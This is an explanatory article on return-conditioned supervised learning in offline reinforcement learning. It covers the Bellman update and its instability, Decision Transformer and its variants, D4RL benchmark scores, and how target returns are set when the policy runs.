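# Return-conditioned supervised learning: training a policy from trajectories and desired returns, and the limits of improving it online

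## Reinforcement learning with and without value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions where the only feedback is a numerical score. Most of its algorithms estimate the total future score each available decision will lead to, then pick the decision with the highest estimate. Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) doesn't use such estimates. It trains a model on records of past behaviour to predict the action taken, given the situation and the total score that followed. To choose an action, one gives the model the current situation and a high score, then takes the action it predicts. The best-known version is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). RCSL's appeal comes largely from the problems with the conventional method.

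### States, actions and returns

A warehouse robot starts at a loading dock. At each step it is in some *state* (here, its location), takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number the task's designer chose in advance. At the dock, it can take a parcel from the shelf beside it, which earns 2 and ends the run, or drive to a far aisle, which uses battery charge and so earns −1. In the aisle, it can pick up a crate for 5 or turn back for 0, and either choice ends the run. One complete run is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards in order is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule that either picks one action in each state or gives each action a probability.

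The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The return is 2 for the parcel, −1 + 5 = 4 for driving to the crate, and −1 for driving out and turning back. The *return-to-go* is the sum from a given step onwards, so the crate episode has a return-to-go of 4 at the dock and 5 in the aisle. The usual goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over any randomness in the policy and the environment. An *online* learner gathers its own episodes as it learns. An *offline* learner has only a fixed dataset produced by another policy, called the *behaviour policy*.

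### The Bellman update

A *value function* gives the expected return under some policy, either from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards, written Q(s, a). The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does in that state on average. An agent that knew Q for the best policy could act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q in every state.

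Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this family, estimates those numbers from single recorded steps. For a step from state s, by action a, with reward r, to the next state s′, it applies the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, and the term is zero if the episode has ended. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make distant rewards count for less; at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its size. An estimate of Q appears on both sides of the arrow, and training an estimate on targets that contain the estimate itself is called *bootstrapping*.

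Suppose the robot's log holds three episodes. In the first, it takes the parcel. In the second, it drives to the aisle and turns back. In the third, a technician has placed it in the aisle at the start, and it picks up the crate. All estimates start at zero, γ = 1, and each sweep of the log uses only the estimates from the previous one. The first sweep gives Q(dock, parcel) = 2, Q(aisle, crate) = 5 and Q(aisle, turn back) = 0. It also gives Q(dock, drive) = −1 + 0 = −1, because the estimates for the aisle were still zero when the sweep began, so taking the parcel looks like the better choice. The second sweep gives Q(dock, drive) = −1 + max(5, 0) = 4, which makes driving the better choice.

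The crate's reward has moved back one step, and in a longer episode further sweeps would carry it back to the start. No episode in the log runs from the dock to the crate. The update combined the outward drive from one trajectory with the pick-up from another, which is called *stitching*. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) illustrate stitching with a dataset of paths from A to B and from B to C, from which a learner can assemble a path from A to C.

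### Why the update becomes unstable

Q-learning provably converges when it stores values in a table and tries every action enough times. This guarantee does not cover Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, or learning from a fixed dataset, which may contain too few trials of some actions.

In ordinary supervised learning each input has a fixed label, but the label in the Bellman update, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), changes whenever the network's weights change. Because one set of weights serves all states, a correction at the dock also changes the estimates for the aisle, on which the dock's next target depends. The standard remedy is a *target network*, a frozen copy of the network that supplies the targets and that the algorithm updates occasionally. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that this slows the shifting of the targets but does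 not stop it. Textbooks call the combination of approximate values, bootstrapping and data from a different policy the "deadly triad" because together they can make estimates diverge.

The training loss is also an unreliable guide to value error. The Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the update, equals the error in the value at one step minus the discounted error at the next, so two large errors can cancel. Rawat trained two value estimators on data that covered 11 of 4,795 possible state–action pairs. One had a Bellman error roughly 1,500 times lower than the other's, but their value errors were statistically indistinguishable, at 7.38 and 7.31.

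Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also introduces a bias, because the largest estimate will on average be too high even when each one is right on average. Rawat computes this bias for two actions whose true values differ by 0.231. It is negligible when the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, but at 0.5 it reaches 0.18, or 79 per cent of the difference that the algorithm has to detect. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated estimate on to earlier states.

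An online learner can partly correct an overestimate because its policy will try the overrated action, collect a disappointing reward and lower the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action. If the aisle also contained a goods lift that the robot never took in any logged episode, the network would still output a value for "take the lift", and nothing in the data would constrain it. If that value happened to be 7, the maximum would select it, Q(dock, drive) would rise to 6, and the resulting policy would head for the lift without any evidence that it should. Longer training on the same log would not help. Rawat works out a small case of this kind, with four state–action pairs, one of which is missing from the data. Setting the missing estimate ten units too high and solving for the rest gives a Bellman error of zero on every recorded pair, although the estimates for those pairs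 are wrong by between 7.4 and 9.

Fu and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can diverge even on an expert's trajectories, which are narrow and leave most actions untried. In Rawat's simulation of a shop pricing perishable stock, repeated Bellman updates without any protection reached 24.7 per cent of the best possible return from 500 logged episodes, while copying the logged prices reached 96.8 per cent. However, the behaviour policy there was already close to optimal, which favours copying.

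Researchers have mostly responded by keeping value functions and constraining them. Many of the resulting algorithms are *actor–critic* methods, which train one network, the critic, to estimate values and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimated values. The actor is the policy. A *reinforcement learning gradient* is an update that shifts actions towards higher estimated return. RCSL is usually compared with the algorithms below. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Rawat and Bista (2026), explains most of them at length.

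| Algorithm | Usual setting | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | Online | Follows a reinforcement learning gradient, but clips each update so that the policy stays near the one that collected the data |
| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) | Online | Actor–critic with a bonus for randomness in the policy, which sustains exploration |
| Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) | Online | Actor–critic with two critics, using the lower of their two estimates as the target |
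| TD3+BC | Offline | TD3 plus a penalty for departing from the logged actions |
| Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) | Offline | Pushes value estimates down across all actions and back up for the logged ones |
| Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) | Offline | Never evaluates an unlogged action; a lopsided regression approximates the best value among the logged ones |

### Imitation, and imitation with a label

The alternative to restraining value functions is to drop them. *Behaviour cloning* treats the log as a labelled dataset, with the state as input and the recorded action as the label, and trains a network by maximum likelihood. The labels stay fixed during training, and the method needs neither bootstrapping nor a maximum over untried actions. However, it copies bad decisions as faithfully as good ones. At the dock, the robot's log shows one parcel and one pointless drive, so a cloned policy would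 choose each half the time.

*Top-% cloning* ranks the timesteps by the return of their episode and imitates only the best X per cent. At X = 100 this is plain cloning, and as X approaches zero it copies the single best trajectory. A small X focuses the policy on good behaviour but leaves it little data to generalise from. Finding the best X requires running the candidate policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do, so Chen and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool. It is useful for checking whether conditioning on returns improves on filtering the data, since an RCSL policy that only matches the best top-% clone shows no such improvement.

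RCSL keeps all the data and uses the return as an extra input. It labels each step in the log with the return-to-go that followed, then trains the network to predict the action from the state and the label. From the robot's log, the network learns that at the dock a label of 2 goes with taking the parcel and a label of −1 goes with driving off. When the policy runs, the user supplies a high *target return*, and the network outputs the action that accompanied such returns in the data. The user can also request a higher return than the data contain, such as 4 at the dock. No trajectory in the log earned 4 from there, so the network's action depends entirely on how it generalises.

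### Where the idea came from

In 2004 Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich asked whether a reinforcement learning problem could be converted into a supervised one and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this." A reward measures how good an action was but doesn't identify the right action, as a supervised label does. In 2019, three papers from two groups got around this difficulty by treating each recorded action as the right one for obtaining the return that followed it.

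Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, whose drafts go back to 2017, proposed giving rewards to the network as inputs instead of having it predict them. The network receives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. Any stretch of past experience correctly demonstrates the command it happened to fulfil, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), including Schmidhuber, turned this into a working algorithm and ran the first experiments in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They concede that the algorithm does not formally maximise expected return. It trains a policy to obey commands, and they then command higher returns.

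Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently arrived at nearly the same scheme in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their explanation is perhaps the clearest. An action that led to a mediocre return is a perfect training example for a policy asked to achieve that return. They reported that their method performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. Their stronger variant conditioned the policy on the advantage instead of the return, which required fitting a value function.

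The methods in all three papers were online. The policy collected episodes, the training step relabelled them with the returns they had achieved, and the next round of commands was more ambitious. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets, using a transformer, the architecture of modern language models, to read a whole stretch of the trajectory. They gave two reasons for not using value functions. Sequence modelling avoids bootstrapping, which is one part of the deadly triad, and it needs no discount factor, which can make a policy short-sighted. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) places *Decision Transformer* and the 2019 papers on commands in one framework, in which a policy is conditioned on commands and trained with a supervised loss.

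### D4RL and the normalised score

Nearly all comparisons between these methods use D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically a million steps, with a simulator for scoring the trained policy.

The most common tasks are simulated locomotion problems (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), each with several datasets of different quality. The *random* dataset comes from a policy with random initial weights. For *medium*, Fu and colleagues trained an agent with SAC, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour; Chen and colleagues put its score at about a third of an expert's. *Medium-replay* contains all the experience the agent stored while training to that level, so it mixes poor early attempts with competent later ones and is often much smaller than *medium*. *Medium-expert*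 combines medium data with an equal amount from an expert.

Other tasks use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that must hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. The *human* dataset has only 25 demonstrations per task. To make the *cloned* dataset, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed the resulting trajectories in equal parts with the demonstrations. In the maze tasks, which are designed to test stitching, a four-legged robot earns a single point for reaching the goal.

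Since raw returns differ enormously between tasks, D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135 for HalfCheetah. A policy that averages 5,000 therefore has a normalized score of 100 × 5,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 42.5. One point equals about 124 units of return. On the pen task, one point equals about 30 units, based on the reference returns of 96.26 and 3,076.83 given in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022).

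The "expert" score of 100 means different things in different tasks. In the locomotion tasks it is the performance of a SAC agent, and other methods do score above 100. In the hand tasks it is the performance of a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved with reinforcement learning. In the mazes it is an estimate of the maximum, and the score amounts to the percentage of runs that reach the goal. An average over several kinds of task therefore combines scores measured against different standards.

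Published scores may also somewhat overstate how well methods work in real offline use. Fu and colleagues set aside separate tasks for tuning because earlier work had adjusted its settings by testing in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do. They also list randomness in the environment, as in financial markets or medicine, among the properties the benchmark does not explore in depth. A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence about tasks where much of the return depends on chance.

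## Training a policy on trajectories labelled with their returns

Before RCSL trains the network, a short program labels every step in the log with its return-to-go. Suppose that in a larger warehouse the robot drives to the near aisle, drives on to the far one, loads a crate and picks up a parcel on the way back. The program starts at the last step, the parcel pickup, and works backwards, adding each step's reward to the return-to-go of the step after it.

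| Step | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to near aisle | −1 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| 2 | Drive to far aisle | −1 | −1 + 7 = 6 |
| 3 | Load crate | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 4 | Pick up parcel | 2 | 2 |

After the robot drives, the label rises from 5 to 7 because it no longer includes the penalty for driving. The label of 7 for loading the crate includes the reward for the parcel that came later, so a label credits an action with every reward that followed, whether or not the action caused it.

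Some implementations use an average instead of the sum. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) divided the return-to-go by the number of steps left before the maximum episode length, which treats an episode that ended early as if it had continued with zero reward. They found this important. With a limit of ten steps, the crate's label would be 7/8, or about 0.9. Dividing by the two steps that actually remained would give 3.5, and would similarly inflate the label of a walking robot that fell over after a few good steps.

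### From a trajectory to a loss

The Decision Transformer (DT) arranges each trajectory as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because the model has to choose actions based on future reward, and the rewards in its input would all be past ones. Each item becomes a *token*, a vector of fixed length (128 numbers in their main experiments). Separate linear layers convert returns, states and actions, and images go through a convolutional network. The model then adds a learned vector for the timestep to all three tokens of that step.

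Training draws windows of K consecutive steps from the log, where K is the *context length*, so the transformer receives 3K tokens at a time. In each layer, self-attention replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the window, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. A *causal mask* sets the weight of every later token to zero. Without it, the network could copy the recorded action aₜ from the input. The model predicts aₜ from its output at the position of sₜ, which depends only on Rₜ, sₜ and earlier tokens in the window. Each window yields K predictions, the first with one step of context and the last with K.

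For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the loss is the mean squared error between the recorded action and the predicted action âₜ:

L = (1/K) Σₜ (aₜ − âₜ)²

For discrete actions it is the negative log-likelihood, −(1/K) Σₜ log π(aₜ | Rₜ, sₜ, earlier tokens), which is small when the policy π gave the recorded action a high probability. Squared error is the same loss for a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width, and online versions of DT learn the width as well. Chen and colleagues also tried making the network predict states and returns, which did not improve performance. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

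```
for each trajectory in the log:
    R[T] = r[T]
    for t = T-1 down to 1:
        R[t] = r[t] + R[t+1]

repeat 100,000 times:
    draw 64 windows of K consecutive steps (R, s, a)
    tokens = interleave(embed(R), embed(s), embed(a)) + embed(timestep)
    h      = transformer(tokens, causal_mask)
    a_hat  = linear(h at the positions of the states)
    loss   = mean((a_hat - a)^2)
    update the weights by gradient descent on loss
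```

For locomotion, Chen and colleagues used K = 20, three layers and one attention head. The model has about 1.1 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. When the policy runs, the program subtracts each reward from the target return as soon as the reward arrives. The policy therefore reacts to actual results at every step instead of planning once (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

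### What the loss learns

Take every step in the log with a particular state s and return-to-go g. The average negative log-likelihood over those steps is −Σₐ P(a|s,g) log π(a|s,g), where P(a|s,g) is the share of them in which the behaviour policy took action a. This quantity is smallest when π equals P. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training therefore reproduces P(a|s,g), and Bayes' rule splits that into three parts:

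π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

Here β(a|s) is how often the behaviour policy chose action a in state s, P(g|s,a) is how often the return was g after that action, and P(g|s) is how often it was g after any action. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) read the formula as a reweighting of the behaviour policy, in which an action gains probability if it led to the requested return more often than the behaviour policy's choices did overall.

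Suppose a robot can send a load by belt or by lift, and the log contains 1,000 episodes, each with a return of 0, 5 or 10.

| Action | Return 0 | Return 5 | Return 10 | Episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 400 | 360 | 40 | 800 | 2.75 |
| Lift | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 6.00 |
| Both | 440 | 440 | 120 | 1,000 | 3.40 |

The behaviour policy chose the lift 20 per cent of the time. If the user requests a return of 10, the formula gives the lift a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.12, or 67 per cent, and the belt 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.12, or 33 per cent. The lift's probability falls to 18 per cent for a requested return of 5 and 9 per cent for a requested return of 0.

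The policy conditioned on 10 earns 4.92 on average (two-thirds of 6 plus one-third of 2.75). That is more than the behaviour policy's 3.40, but less than the 6 that the lift alone would earn and less than half of the return requested. The policy still chooses the belt a third of the time because the behaviour policy used it so often that its rare successes make up a third of the episodes that returned 10. Had the log contained equal numbers of belt and lift episodes, with the same success rates, the policy would have chosen the lift 89 per cent of the time. If the program took the most probable action instead of sampling, as is common with discrete actions, it would choose the lift every time.

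Squared error, by contrast, is smallest at the average of the recorded actions, so if the belt were on the robot's left and the lift on its right, the network would steer between them. A *categorical* output, which divides the range of actions into bins and gives each a probability, avoids this. Emmons and colleagues found that it matched or beat a single bell curve on all of their low-dimensional goal-reaching tasks.

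In the formula, P(g|s,a) is the distribution of returns when the behaviour policy makes all the later decisions, so an action looks good only if it turned out well under that policy. The formula also treats a return of 10 reached by luck the same as one reached by good decisions, a weakness that *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines. If the return g never occurred after state s, P(g|s) is zero and the formula is undefined.

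### What conditioning adds to top-% cloning

In the belt-and-lift example, top-% cloning could keep the best 12 per cent of episodes, the 120 that returned 10. Of these, 80 used the lift and 40 the belt, so the clone would choose the lift 67 per cent of the time, as the conditioned policy does. With unlimited data, the other 880 episodes would help only by letting the same network handle other target returns.

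Low-return episodes can be useful when data are scarce. A poor episode can still help a network learn how to keep a robot upright. In the error bounds of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, top-% cloning learns only from the fraction of the data it keeps, while RCSL learns from all of it. However, an RCSL network has to represent a policy for every return, which may take a larger model and cancel some of the gain. Top-% cloning also ranks whole episodes, so it discards an episode that began with a serious mistake and then went perfectly, whereas return-to-go labels mark the later steps of that episode as good.

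The experiments are mostly consistent with this account. On eight D4RL-style control datasets, Chen and colleagues' DT scored within two points of the best top-% clone, which was trained on the 10 per cent of the data with the highest returns and averaged 56.7. On Atari games, where they used only 1 per cent of the available data, the 10 per cent clone scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while DT scored 267.5 and 106.1, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. On Qbert, however, DT scored 15.4, below the 17.3 from cloning all the data.

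Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, fine-tuned a small language model on different amounts of data to write customer-service replies. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human one. The filtered model learned only from high-reward replies, while the conditioned model learned from all of them, with the return as an extra token. With 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data from the MultiWOZ dialogue collection, the conditioned model succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time and the filtered model 15.0 per cent. With 80 per cent of the data, the filtered model was slightly ahead, at 17.9 per cent against 17.1. On a second collection, the conditioned model led by more than a point at both sizes.

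Conditioning on return can also act much like filtering the training data. Emmons and colleagues trained a return-conditioned policy on Walker2d's medium-expert data. When they varied the target return, the achieved return matched that of either the medium policy or the expert and never fell in between.

### The results of 2021

*Decision Transformer* (DT) attracted attention because a plain supervised loss seemed to match specialised offline algorithms. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, DT averaged 74.7, while Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the strongest value-based method in the comparison, averaged 63.9. However, the CQL scores came from the original CQL paper, which used an older version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets. DT's lead was therefore due in large part to comparing scores from different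 dataset versions.

The Atari comparison used 500,000 recorded steps per game and three training runs. DT scored higher than CQL on Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) and Seaquest (2.5 to 1.7), slightly lower on Pong (106.1 to 111.9), and much lower on Qbert (15.4 to 104.2). The Breakout lead is uncertain because DT's scores varied by 97.5 between runs.

Two other experiments tested rewards that arrive long after the actions that earn them. A return-to-go label includes a late reward from the first step, whereas a Bellman update has to carry it back one step at a time. In Key-to-Door, an agent passes through three rooms and receives a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, DT succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues withheld all the rewards in Hopper until the last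 step. On the medium-replay data, CQL's score fell from 48.6 to 2.0 and DT's only from 82.7 to 78.5.

Conditioning on returns explains little of this, because top-% cloning did about as well, reaching 95.1 per cent in Key-to-Door and keeping its score in Hopper. Both methods evaluate actions by the outcome of the whole recorded trajectory.

### Transformer or plain network

Chen and colleagues attributed part of DT's performance to the transformer. Emmons and colleagues tested this with RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), which uses an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network receives only the current state and the average future reward. Its average score on twelve locomotion datasets was 54.7, compared with 57.0 for DT. The transformer and the history it receives therefore added about two points there, and most of the performance came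 from the supervised set-up. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022) also tests whether the transformer matters, by replacing it with an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network whose computation grows only linearly with the length of the input.

Network size and regularisation mattered more. The best networks were generally larger than is usual in online reinforcement learning, which makes sense for a policy that has to cover every level of return. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations but hurt on Hopper's medium-expert data.

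RCSL's training loss is stable and well understood, but it is a poor guide to these choices. On the kitchen tasks, Emmons and colleagues compared three settings of network width and dropout. The losses on held-out data were nearly identical, but the returns of the resulting policies differed by a factor of up to 1.4. A builder therefore still has to run the candidates in the environment, as with top-% cloning.

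In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention layers in DT with small convolution filters that combine only the current and previous steps. They reasoned that the next state in these tasks depends only on the present state and action, so attention over a long history is of little use. The filters have about 8,000 parameters, compared with 198,000 in the attention layers they replace. The average score rose from 76.4 to 82.2 on locomotion tasks and from 62.2 to 86.2 on eight Atari games. Replacing only some of the attention layers raised the Atari average further, to 94.7.

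### How much history to include

Evidence on the effect of context length differs by domain. When Chen and colleagues cut the context on Atari to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. The drop was surprising because each state already contained several video frames, which should have been enough to act on. Chen and colleagues suggested that a longer history lets the model identify which of the many policies in the data produced the actions.

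Shortening DT's context has only a small effect in locomotion. When Kim and colleagues reduced it from 20 steps to 2, the average for the medium and medium-replay datasets fell from 77.0 to 72.5 in Hopper and from 73.4 to 71.6 in Walker2d. In HalfCheetah it stayed at about 39, even after they removed the attention layers. *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (2023) reports that DT's gains from longer context level off at about three to five steps.

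A long context may not be essential even on Atari, since the convolutional model used only 8 steps, compared with DT's 30 or 50. More input can also lower performance, as leaving past actions out of the sequence raised DT's score on Hopper's medium-replay data from 82.2 to 85.6.

### What to condition on

A return is a single number that does not specify where the robot should go. For tasks with a clear destination, Emmons and colleagues also tried conditioning the policy on a goal. They labelled earlier actions with a state the robot reached later in the same episode, treating that state as the goal.

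| Average score | Cloning, no condition | Return-conditioned | Goal-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (six datasets) | 16.7 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Franka Kitchen (three datasets) | 51.5 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

In the mazes, conditioning on the goal doubled the score. Emmons and colleagues speculate that a location helps the network generalise across space, which a return cannot do. In the kitchen tasks, conditioning on goals added only 2.5 points to plain cloning's score, and conditioning on returns made the policy fail almost completely, so a badly chosen condition can be much worse than none. Goal-conditioning requires the designer to know what earns the reward, while return-conditioning needs only the recorded rewards.

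### How the return enters the network

In DT, the return is one token among many, and the network can learn to make little use of it. Kim and colleagues tested this on Hopper's medium data by replacing the returns with zeros when the policy ran. DT's score barely changed, so on that dataset it was close to plain behaviour cloning. The convolutional model's score fell by more than 40 per cent. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) likewise notes that DT spreads the return through self-attention and achieves returns that do not align with the target.

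Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that most of the return tokens are redundant. In the warehouse episode, the first three returns-to-go are 5, 6 and 7. Subtracting each return from the one before it gives the rewards already received, −1 and −1, so the sequence contains the latest return plus a record of past rewards. In the standard model of decision-making under partial observation, past rewards add no information about the current state beyond that in past observations and actions. The policy therefore needs only the latest return token.

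Decoupled DT gives the transformer only states and actions. It uses the return at the end, through *adaptive layer normalisation*, which standardises the transformer's output, then scales and shifts it by values that a single linear layer calculates from the return. The average score over the nine locomotion datasets rises from 75.0 for DT to 82.6, but almost half of the total gain comes from Hopper-medium, where the score rises from 68.3 to 99.4.

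Removing redundant tokens doesn't explain most of this improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested a DT that kept the original design but masked out all the earlier returns, and it averaged only 75.3. Removing the tokens reduces computation, but the higher scores seem to come from letting the return act directly on the output.

Later in 2026, the same group generalised the design as SlimDT. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining the return with the states, before or after the transformer. All of them shorten the sequence by a third. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, the transformer needs about 4/9 as much computation. Decoupled DT's arrangement worked best for locomotion.

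Adaptive layer normalisation failed, however, in D4RL's simulated-hand tasks. Rewards there can jump after a tiny change in the state, so past rewards may signal events that the states barely show, and the redundancy argument no longer holds. The best results came from *cross-attention*, which lets each state attend to the whole sequence of returns. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.1 on six hand datasets, compared with 32.2 for DT, but they chose the best of eight variants separately for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3. A much simpler method, which expands the return into 64 numbers and appends them to the state, averaged 45.6.

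## Setting the target return when the policy runs

A trained RCSL policy needs a target return before it can act. The program gives the network this target with the first state, carries out the predicted action, subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and gives the network the remainder with the next state.

```
target = the return to ask for
state  = start of the episode
until the episode ends:
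    action        = policy(last K targets, states and actions)
    reward, state = environment(action)
    target        = target - reward
```

Subtracting each reward from the target keeps the policy's input consistent with the return-to-go labels used in training. In the larger warehouse, the recorded episode earned 5. The table shows the target before each step in three cases: the robot repeats that episode after a request for 5, the robot repeats it after a request for 3, and someone has already removed the crate.

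| Step | Reward | Asked for 5 | Asked for 3 | Asked for 5, no crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to near aisle | −1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Drive to far aisle | −1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3. Load crate | 5 (0 if missing) | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 4. Pick up parcel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| End | | 0 | −2 | 5 |

In the ordinary run, the targets match the training labels at every step and end at zero. If the initial target is 3, the crate brings it to 0 and the parcel brings it to −2, which the robot could then meet only by losing reward. When rewards are never negative, no training label is below zero, so the network has not been trained on negative targets. DT often keeps collecting reward anyway. In tests reported in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, a DT trained on medium-replay data from a four-legged robot overshot every target, and its remaining return fell well below zero.

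The missing crate causes the opposite problem. The target is still 7 when only a parcel worth 2 is left, but that step was always labeled 2 in the log. A sensible initial target can therefore become one that the policy never saw in training during an episode. Policies that condition on average future reward, as in RvS, are more exposed to this. With a limit of ten steps, a remaining target of 7 is an average of 1 per step at step 4, but 7 per step if the robot still hasn't earned it at step 10.

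### Why the choice matters

Training produces a family of policies, one for each target return, and the user selects one by setting the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a target that is too low can make the agent imitate mediocre trajectories, while one that is too high can take the network outside its training data.

Chen and colleagues set DT's targets by hand. On Atari, they set the target at roughly the highest return in the dataset for Breakout and Pong, and roughly five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. For locomotion, they based the targets on expert performance (3,600 for Hopper and 5,000 for Walker2d), but used only half of it for HalfCheetah (6,000) because that worked better. On HalfCheetah's medium data, DT scored 42.6, which corresponds to a return of about 5,000, below even the reduced target.

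On some datasets, the target return determines whether the policy works at all. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) conditioned RvS on the expert's return for every dataset. RvS scored 16.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data and −0.4, slightly worse than random actions, on medium-replay. Plain behaviour cloning, which takes no target return, scores about 43 and 37 on the same datasets.

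### How closely the achieved return follows the target

Chen and colleagues varied Decision Transformer's target return over a wide range and plotted the return it achieved. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Seaquest, the model could exceed the best episode return in its training data when given a higher target.

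Other tests found an upper limit. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, pretrained a policy on Hopper's medium data. Its return rose with the target up to about 0.85 on their rescaled axis, then levelled off. (Online training flattened most of the curve, a change that belongs with the discussion of slow online improvement.)

More recent plots of achieved return against target return are less favourable. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several Decision Transformer variants at targets 100 points apart, with 30 episodes per target. They found large gaps between target and achieved return throughout, and HalfCheetah policies that barely responded to the target.

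The type of data may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their locomotion plots from medium-replay data, which vary widely in quality, whereas data from a single policy offer little variation to select from by changing the target. Correlation is also a weak test of whether a policy reaches its target, because the returns of a policy that always achieved half the requested return would correlate perfectly with its targets.

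### Targets that no trajectory reached

If no training trajectory achieved the target return from a given state, the policy's action depends on how the network generalises, as with the request for 4 at the dock. DT's result on Seaquest shows that this extrapolation can succeed, but the method does not guarantee it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three possible outcomes when the target exceeds the best return in the data. Ideally, the achieved return keeps rising with the target, but it can also stay level or collapse. On Walker2d, DT's return stayed level with all three types of dataset. RvS's return also stayed level with medium and medium-expert data but collapsed with medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns and few examples show which actions go with a high return label.

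Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the architecture explained the difference. DT receives the return as a separate token, so its attention layers can ignore an unusual value and still predict a reasonable action from the states. RvS receives the state and return together and cannot separate them. To test this explanation, they joined the return to the state inside DT so that attention could not ignore it. The modified DT followed its target closely, but its performance dropped quickly once the target was outside the range of the data.

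DT therefore seems to tolerate extreme targets for the same reason that it responds poorly to ordinary ones. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* supports this with measurements of attention in DT's first layer, where the return tokens received very little weight. The paper adds a separate attention step that can look only at returns, which reduced the average absolute gap between target and achieved return by 54.9 per cent on simulated robots and 34.4 per cent on Atari. This helps a designer who wants, say, game opponents at several skill levels, but a user who only wants the highest score may prefer a policy that ignores impossible targets.

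### Fixed targets

The simplest rule is to set the target to a multiple of an expert's return. Wang and colleagues say the usual practice is to start above the highest return theoretically possible, but that a target far too high or too low hurts DT. Zheng and colleagues used twice the expert return when their policy collected new episodes online. Much larger values did worse, as did schedules that followed quantiles of the best returns so far. A user with only a log may not know the expert return that this rule requires.

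Setting the target to the highest return in the dataset requires no outside knowledge, but that return can come from one lucky episode. A high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, has more examples near it and depends less on luck, but sets a lower target. Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS with targets of 0.8 and 1.0 times the dataset's maximum return and 1.0 and 2.0 times the expert's return. No setting was best in every case. On Walker2d, 0.8 times the maximum worked best with medium data, and the maximum itself worked best with the other two datasets.

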